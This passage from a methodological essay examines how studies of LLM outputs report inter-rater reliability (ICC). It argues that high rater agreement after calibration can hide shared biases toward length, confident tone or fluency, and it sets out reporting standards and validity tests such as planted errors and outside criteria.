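If the surgeons had been equally strict, 900 answers would have given an interval of about 0.95 to 0.96 for accuracy. The published interval is several times wider, which suggests that the surgeons differed in strictness, because estimating such differences from only three people widens the interval. In Yu and colleagues' study, the interval for accuracy is about as narrow as 252 responses allow, so those clinicians probably differed little in strictness.

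The surgeons' ICC was 0.965 in a second round of scoring, but the mean accuracy of one system had risen from 3.80 to 4.78. Vollmer and colleagues link this rise to the surgeons' expectations. They state that the high ICC shows consistency within a round and doesn't address drift between rounds.

### Calibration effort and the published values

Across these medical studies, more calibration does not go with higher agreement.

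| Study | Practice material | Raters | ICC, one rater | ICC, mean of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward safer digital sexual health communication* | 3 responses | 2 | 0.79 to 0.95 | 0.88 to 0.97 (implied) |
| Croxford and colleagues | 3 exemplars, 3 practice cases | 5 | 0.17 to 0.78 (implied) | 0.50 to 0.95 |
| Vollmer and colleagues | 10 responses | 3 | 0.48 to 0.91 (implied) | 0.74 to 0.97 |
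| Yu and colleagues | 30 responses | 5 | 0.55 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.97 |

The two specialists in *Toward safer digital sexual health communication* had the least practice and some of the highest single-rater ICCs. The paper describes its three-response pilot only as a way to get used to the rubric and does not claim that it calibrated the raters. The specialists' highest ICC was 0.95, for actionability. At least half of the actionability scores were 4s, but the specialists disagreed on only 3% of answers, so the remaining variation was enough to produce a high ICC.

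Calibration may still be useful. The studies differ in their rubrics, outputs and raters, and a team that expects low agreement may calibrate for longer. But a high ICC doesn't prove that the calibration worked, and a long calibration isn't a reason to expect one.

### What to report

A reader needs six pieces of information to interpret an ICC:

- **The version.** "ICC = 0.87" could mean consistency or absolute agreement. The paper should name one and say why it suits the use of the scores.
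- **The number of raters, k, and whether the value is for one rater or their mean.** Giving both costs one extra column. If the final score is a median, the paper should say so, because the average-rater ICC describes a mean. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the value of 0.90 for the correctness of answers to patients' questions would be about 0.86 for the median they used, if errors are normally distributed.
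- **The confidence interval and the number of distinct outputs.** With both, a reader can spot an impossible interval like those in the PDSQI-9 table. Repeated ratings of the same summary don't count as more summaries.
- **The software, including the package and function.** Vollmer and colleagues name the *pingouin* package and its version. A paper should also explain how the calculation handled missing scores, which may be why the two values for Synthesized differ.
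- **The distribution of scores for each attribute and model.** It shows whether restricted range could explain a low ICC.
- **What happened to the calibration outputs.** The paper should say how many there were, whether the ICC excludes them, and whether the main scores are the ones raters gave before any discussion.

A few sentences can cover all of this. In an invented study that ranks models, they might read: "Three physicians independently scored the same 60 summaries from two models. We calculated the consistency ICC for accuracy with the *psych* package in R. It was 0.66 for one physician (95% interval 0.53 to 0.77) and 0.85 for the mean of three (0.78 to 0.91). No scores were missing. Model A received a 4 or 5 in 70% of its scores, and model B in 45%. We excluded the ten calibration summaries and used the scores from before any discussion."

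## Validity studies: why raters who agree can still be wrong

An ICC limits how valid a set of scores can be, but it doesn't show how close the scores come to that limit. Raters can agree because they all recognize quality, or because they all respond to something else, such as a confident tone.

### The ceiling that reliability sets

A physician's score for a summary has a repeatable part, which other physicians of the same kind would reproduce, and random error. The error has no connection with the summary's true quality, so only the repeatable part can link the score to quality. Random error also spreads the scores out, and a correlation divides by that spread. Together these give

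correlation of scores with quality = correlation of the repeatable part with quality × √reliability

The correlation on the right can't be more than 1, so the correlation between scores and true quality can't be more than √reliability. That ceiling is 0.50 for a reliability of 0.25, 0.63 for 0.40 and 0.95 for 0.90.

The ICC for accuracy ratings on the PDSQI-9 is 0.43 for one physician and 0.79 for the mean of five. The square roots of these values, 0.66 and 0.89, are the highest correlations the ratings could be expected to have with another measure. When every rater scores every text, this ceiling should be calculated from the consistency version of the ICC, because a rater who is harsher by the same amount on every text doesn't change the correlation.

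Researchers can't observe true quality directly, so they compare the raters' scores with another imperfect measure, such as a pharmacist's count of errors in each summary. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation, so the maximum expected correlation is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.50, this maximum is 0.63. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.45 by 0.63 gives 0.71, an estimate of what the correlation would be without random error. Statisticians call this adjustment the correction for attenuation. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) applies it to ratings of classroom teaching.

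### How the ICC can rise without any gain in validity

The part of a score that raters share may reflect more than quality. Suppose one rater's scores have a variance of 1, made up of three uncorrelated parts: 0.3 from true quality, 0.1 from an irrelevant cue that sways every rater (say, fluency), and 0.6 from the rater's own error. Raters share the first two parts, so the ICC is 0.40. The correlation between one rater's scores and true quality is √0.3, or about 0.55.

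Now the raters hold a calibration session and persuade one another that a good summary reads smoothly. This moves 0.4 of the variance from error to shared reliance on that cue. The ICC doubles to 0.80, but quality still accounts for 0.3 of the variance, so the correlation between ratings and quality stays at 0.55. The table compares this session with one that teaches the raters to recognize quality.

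| | Quality / cue / error | ICC, one rater | Correlation with quality, one rater | ICC, mean of five | Correlation with quality, mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration | 0.3 / 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Raters learn the cue | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Raters learn quality | 0.7 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The last two rows have the same ICC, so a team that looks only at the ICC can't tell which of the two sessions it held.

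Learning the cue makes the panel's mean rating a worse measure of quality. Before calibration, the raters' errors were independent, and averaging the five ratings mostly canceled them. After calibration, the raters share a preference that averaging doesn't remove, so the mean's correlation with quality falls from 0.76 to 0.60 while the ICC rises from 0.77 to 0.95. A team that compares chatbots on the panel's mean would have done better to skip the calibration session.

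The assumption that the parts are uncorrelated matters, because fluent outputs may be better or worse than clumsy ones. If fluency and quality were correlated at 0.3 and the raters weighted them as before, learning the cue would raise one rater's correlation with quality from 0.61 to 0.68. If fluency and quality were correlated at −0.3, the rater's correlation with quality would fall from 0.48 to 0.38. Relying on a cue therefore does the most harm when the cue makes bad outputs look good.

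### Tone, length and fluency

A confident tone can mislead raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told LLMs to write in either an authoritative tone or a cautious, uncertain one. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked whether each response contained a factual error. Hosking and his colleagues then carefully checked a subset of the responses themselves.

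| Instructed tone | Responses with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authors counted the most errors in the assertive responses, but the crowdworkers thought those had the fewest. The cautious responses probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

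This problem was hard to detect from the crowdworkers' agreement, because raters who all overlook the same error agree that there is none. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of raters, Hosking and colleagues measured agreement on factual errors using Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement, and got 0.64, which they called good.

That earlier experiment also revealed a halo effect. Some responses answered a different prompt from the one shown. The crowdworkers rightly called these responses irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

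The crowdworkers earned 60 pence for checking two responses, and the authors admit that their own ratings may be biased. Experts with more time would probably catch more errors, but expertise doesn't remove every bias. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 458 reviewers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each scored either the original or a padded version of one of ten reviews of scientific papers. The padding consisted of repeated summaries and text copied from the papers' abstracts, and it increased the average length from 268 to 755 words without adding anything useful. The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals.

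People wrote those reviews, so the size of the effect may differ for LLM text. Even so, a bias of this size could easily go unnoticed in an ICC. If half the outputs were padded, the gap of 0.56 points would add only 0.08 to the output variance. But a model that always padded its answers would gain more than half a point over a concise one, and adding raters with the same bias would not reduce that advantage.

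Fluency is harder to discount because it often comes with real quality. *CLExEval* (2026), an evaluation of clinical reasoning, found a correlation of only 0.48 between how well LLMs communicated and how precise their diagnoses were. On one level of its cases, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.88 for communication and 0.45 for diagnostic precision. The study also gave failed answers to four small LLMs acting as judges. One approved all 138 it was given, so two copies of it would agree perfectly on these answers and be wrong every time. Even the most critical judge approved 48%.

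### A reliability result presented as validity

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, compared six chatbots' answers to 20 questions about a rare disease that attacks the optic nerves and spinal cord. Three specialists attended a training session, received a manual with examples, and scored all 120 answers independently without knowing which chatbot had written them. The absolute-agreement ICCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.76 for a single specialist's scores and from 0.78 to 0.90 for the mean of all three specialists' scores. The paper concludes that the ratings were reliable, "thereby supporting the validity of the subsequent comparative analyses".

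There is a reasonable defense of this sentence. Reliability is necessary for validity, and if the ICC for the mean had been 0.10, its ceiling would have been 0.32 and the comparison would have meant little. The reported ICCs do rule out that problem. They don't rule out a shared mistake, though, and a reader could easily take the sentence to mean that the specialists had measured what the rubric names. (The paper also says that all five ICCs for the mean exceed 0.85, but only those for completeness and safety do.)

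Completeness had the highest ICC of the five qualities, but the chatbots' average completeness scores closely follow the length of their answers, so the raters may have agreed because they were judging length.

| Chatbot | Average length (Chinese characters) | Completeness | Reading difficulty | Readability, rated by specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-plus | 2,126 | 4.12 | 15.7 | 3.68 |
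| ChatGPT-5.4 | 1,750 | 4.07 | 14.4 | 3.82 |
| Kimi-2.5 | 1,624 | 3.82 | 22.0 | 3.25 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 1,535 | 3.92 | 13.5 | 3.87 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 1,094 | 3.60 | 14.4 | 4.08 |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 971 | 3.18 | 18.2 | 3.58 |

Across the six chatbots, length and completeness have a correlation of 0.92. Longer answers may well cover more, so this doesn't prove bias. The paper acknowledges that length may have influenced the scores and suggests counting the clinically relevant points per 100 characters. Counting how many of the expected points each answer includes would test completeness more directly, because a concise answer can score well per character and still leave out a warning.

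The specialists agreed less on readability, with an ICC of 0.58 for one specialist, but there is better evidence that they were judging the right thing. A text-analysis program measured how difficult the answers were to read, and its averages for the six chatbots had a correlation of −0.92 with the specialists' readability scores. Six chatbots are too few for a precise estimate, and neither measure shows what patients understood.

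### Planting errors

A more direct test is to change the quality of some outputs deliberately and see whether the scores change. *MedVAL* (2025), a study of how well LLMs check medical text, includes the basic setup. The researchers instructed an LLM to produce medical texts with errors of different severity. Physicians graded the risk of each text from 1 to 4 and listed its errors without knowing that any were deliberate. They listed an average of 0.14 errors per text at the lowest risk grade and 3.24 at the highest.

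That rise shows that the physicians' grades are consistent with their own lists of errors. To test whether those lists are accurate, a team would compare them with a record of the planted errors. The team would first have to check every text, because an LLM may ignore an instruction to make a mistake or add unrequested ones.

To tell whether raters are responding to quality or to a cue such as polish, the team can vary both. Suppose it starts with 20 correct summaries and makes four versions of each: correct and plain, correct and polished, wrong dose and plain, wrong dose and polished. Each rater sees only one version of a summary. If the wrong dose lowers the accuracy score by 1.5 points and polish raises it by 0.1, the raters are mostly judging accuracy. If those effects are 0.3 and 0.6, they are mostly judging style, regardless of their ICC. The correct versions also show how often raters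 object to correct content.

### What the PDSQI-9 tests show

Croxford and colleagues tested their rubric for hospital summaries more thoroughly than most teams do. They followed a framework by the psychologist Samuel Messick, who treated validity as a single judgment based on several kinds of evidence, only one of which is agreement between raters.

| Evidence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Nine physicians, developers and data scientists revised the rubric in three rounds | The pilot testers agreed on the definitions |
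| Expected relationships | Correlation of scores with the length of the patient's notes | −0.31 for Thorough, −0.20 for Succinct, −0.19 for Organized |
| Structure | Factor analysis of eight attributes | Four factors explain 58% of the variance |
| Generalizability | ICC and alpha, and a comparison of junior with senior physicians | No significant difference by seniority (p = 0.19) |
| Known groups | Comparison of the best with the worst summaries | p < 0.001 |

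The factor analysis is the best evidence against a general halo. Accurate, Comprehensible and Thorough each formed a nearly separate factor, so the physicians didn't simply turn one overall impression into eight scores. Accuracy scores were only weakly related to comprehensibility scores, perhaps partly because the comprehensibility scores fell in a narrow range.

The correlations with note length are weaker evidence. They go in the expected direction, since long records are harder to summarize, but a correlation of −0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variance. The study also tested several attributes, and only the result for Thorough would clearly remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

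The known-groups test compared GPT-4o's summaries from error-free instructions with the error-prompted summaries from the two smaller models. (The paper calls this discriminant validity, a term that usually means a measure is unrelated to things it shouldn't measure.) If the raters had been unable to tell these groups apart, they could not have been judging quality. The test succeeded, which shows that rubric scores respond to large differences between summaries.

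The test can't show which differences the raters noticed. The groups differ in both model and instructions, so they probably differ in length, layout and style as well as in errors. Raters who looked only for citations might also have told the groups apart. The test also doesn't show whether physicians can find the one dangerous summary among many good ones, and a p-value doesn't measure the size of the gap between the groups.

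A sharper test could use the study's existing material to compare GPT-4o summaries written with and without the instruction to invent facts. This would hold the model constant, and because GPT-4o's instructions were mixed at random, the other instructions would balance out on average. If the summaries written with that instruction had lower accuracy scores but not lower organization scores, that would be good evidence that the physicians could recognize invented facts.

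The rubric also depends heavily on the three senior physicians who trained the raters, because they sat on the panel that wrote it. If they shared a blind spot, they could have passed it on to both junior and senior raters without changing any of the agreement statistics.

### A second panel and an outside criterion

Calibrating a second panel separately can reveal standards that only one panel holds. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, recruited 42 experienced grant reviewers for four panels and drew the panels' applications from the same pool. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report the results as Krippendorff's alpha. Individual reviewers hardly agreed before discussion (0.08). Afterward, each panel had settled on its own scores, with agreement of 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them.

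These reviewers rescored applications they had just discussed, so the 0.67 doesn't predict how well they would agree on new ones. For LLM text, a team would calibrate two panels with no contact between them and have both score the same new outputs. In the shared-cue example, suppose one panel learns to reward polish and the other length, and the two are unrelated. Two raters from the same panel would have an ICC of 0.80, while two from different panels would have only 0.40, because their scores share only the quality and the original cue. If both panels learned to reward polish, the ICC between them would also be 0.80, so this check misses biases common to the whole profession.

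An outside criterion can catch errors even when raters agree. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) tested expert judgments of research ideas by having the ideas carried out. The study randomly assigned 43 researchers to ideas from either human experts or an LLM. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the LLM's ideas fell significantly more from their original ratings than scores for the human ideas did, on every measure. For expected effectiveness, the LLM's ideas dropped from 6.00 to 4.13 and the human ideas from 4.83 to 4.78, according to the figures in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

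The first expert reviewers favored the LLM's ideas, but that advantage disappeared when experts scored the ideas after seeing the results. Adding more reviewers who hadn't seen results would have made the estimate of the original preference more precise without correcting it. For hospital summaries, a comparable test would be whether physicians who rely on the summary make the same decisions as physicians who read the full record. Few teams can run that test on every output, but running it on a sample would show whether the rubric scores predict anything that matters to patients.

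### When experts remain unreliable

Raters sometimes disagree even after calibration. In Hardy's data, 63 raters scored videos of mathematics lessons in US elementary schools. They had backgrounds in mathematics, passed a certification exam and attended calibration meetings every two weeks, yet the average rank correlation between two raters ranged from 0.19 to 0.47, depending on the item. Teaching is harder to observe than a page of text, so these correlations don't predict how well raters of LLM outputs will agree.

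The study is relevant to LLM evaluation mainly for its results with language models trained to imitate the raters. For the quality of a teacher's explanations, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.46 with a human rater's, compared with 0.27 between two human raters. By the usual standard of agreement, the models did better than people. But Hardy estimated that lasting differences between teachers accounted for 15% of the variance in the human raters' scores and none of the variance in the models' scores. Hardy suggests that the models had learned speech patterns that accompany high scores but are not specific to good explanations.

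Hardy's analyses also found racial biases in both human and model ratings. A bias that raters share would raise their agreement whenever the people or texts they score differ in the trait that triggers the bias.

Human scores can still be useful when their reliability is low. After correction for attenuation, the estimated correlation among the human raters was 1.0 on the four items Hardy focused on. Hardy reads this as a sign that scores would converge with enough experts, but adds that a value of 1.0 can also arise when errors are not random. A shared bias is one such error, and adding more experts would not remove it.

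### Disagreement as information

Experts may disagree for good reasons, even though calibration is meant to correct disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 LLM responses to invented mental-health messages on eight qualities. They first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. The single-rater ICCs for the eight qualities still ranged only from 0.09 to 0.30.

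Agreement was lowest for boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist's scores averaged 3.82 and another's 2.13. In interviews afterward, the stricter one said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one accepted any response that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 responses that the lenient psychiatrist scored 4, the strict one scored 163 as 2. Averaging those two scores gives 3, which fits neither psychiatrist's interpretation of the criterion.

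Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different but coherent clinical philosophies, and that averaging their scores erases those philosophies. On this view, a longer calibration might have raised the ICC by persuading one psychiatrist to give up a defensible standard. That could have left no rater looking out for users who don't realize the limits of a chatbot.

The evidence that the raters hold three different philosophies is weaker than the evidence that they disagree. Only one rater represents each philosophy, so it is hard to separate the philosophy from that person's habits, and people can find principled reasons for their scores after the fact. The paper is also inconsistent about its harm scales. In the methods section, 5 is the best score on every scale, but in the results, high harm scores mean more harm. The strict psychiatrist averaged above 4.7 on both harm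 scales. If 5 is best, this psychiatrist found the responses nearly harmless, which contradicts the paper's description of one consistently demanding rater.

Raters may also disagree because the user's question is ambiguously worded or lacks context. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether LLM responses met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the question had one of these problems as when nothing was uncertain, but they didn't change when the medicine itself was uncertain. Giving raters the missing information may therefore remove some of the disagreement.

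But this explains only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, and it doesn't refute Jafari and colleagues. Consistent differences in leniency between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the judgments. That figure wouldn't include the effect of a physician being strict on one criterion and lenient on the rest. The model has no term for that pattern, so its effect is part of the remaining 82%, along with noise.

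A team can find out which kind of disagreement it has by having raters score some outputs twice, a few weeks apart, since a difference of principle should reappear. If it does, the team can often split the item into separate questions. For boundaries, raters could judge whether the response says it comes from an AI and, separately, whether it refers the user to a professional. The two psychiatrists could probably agree on both answers, and the paper could then report how each chatbot does under either standard.
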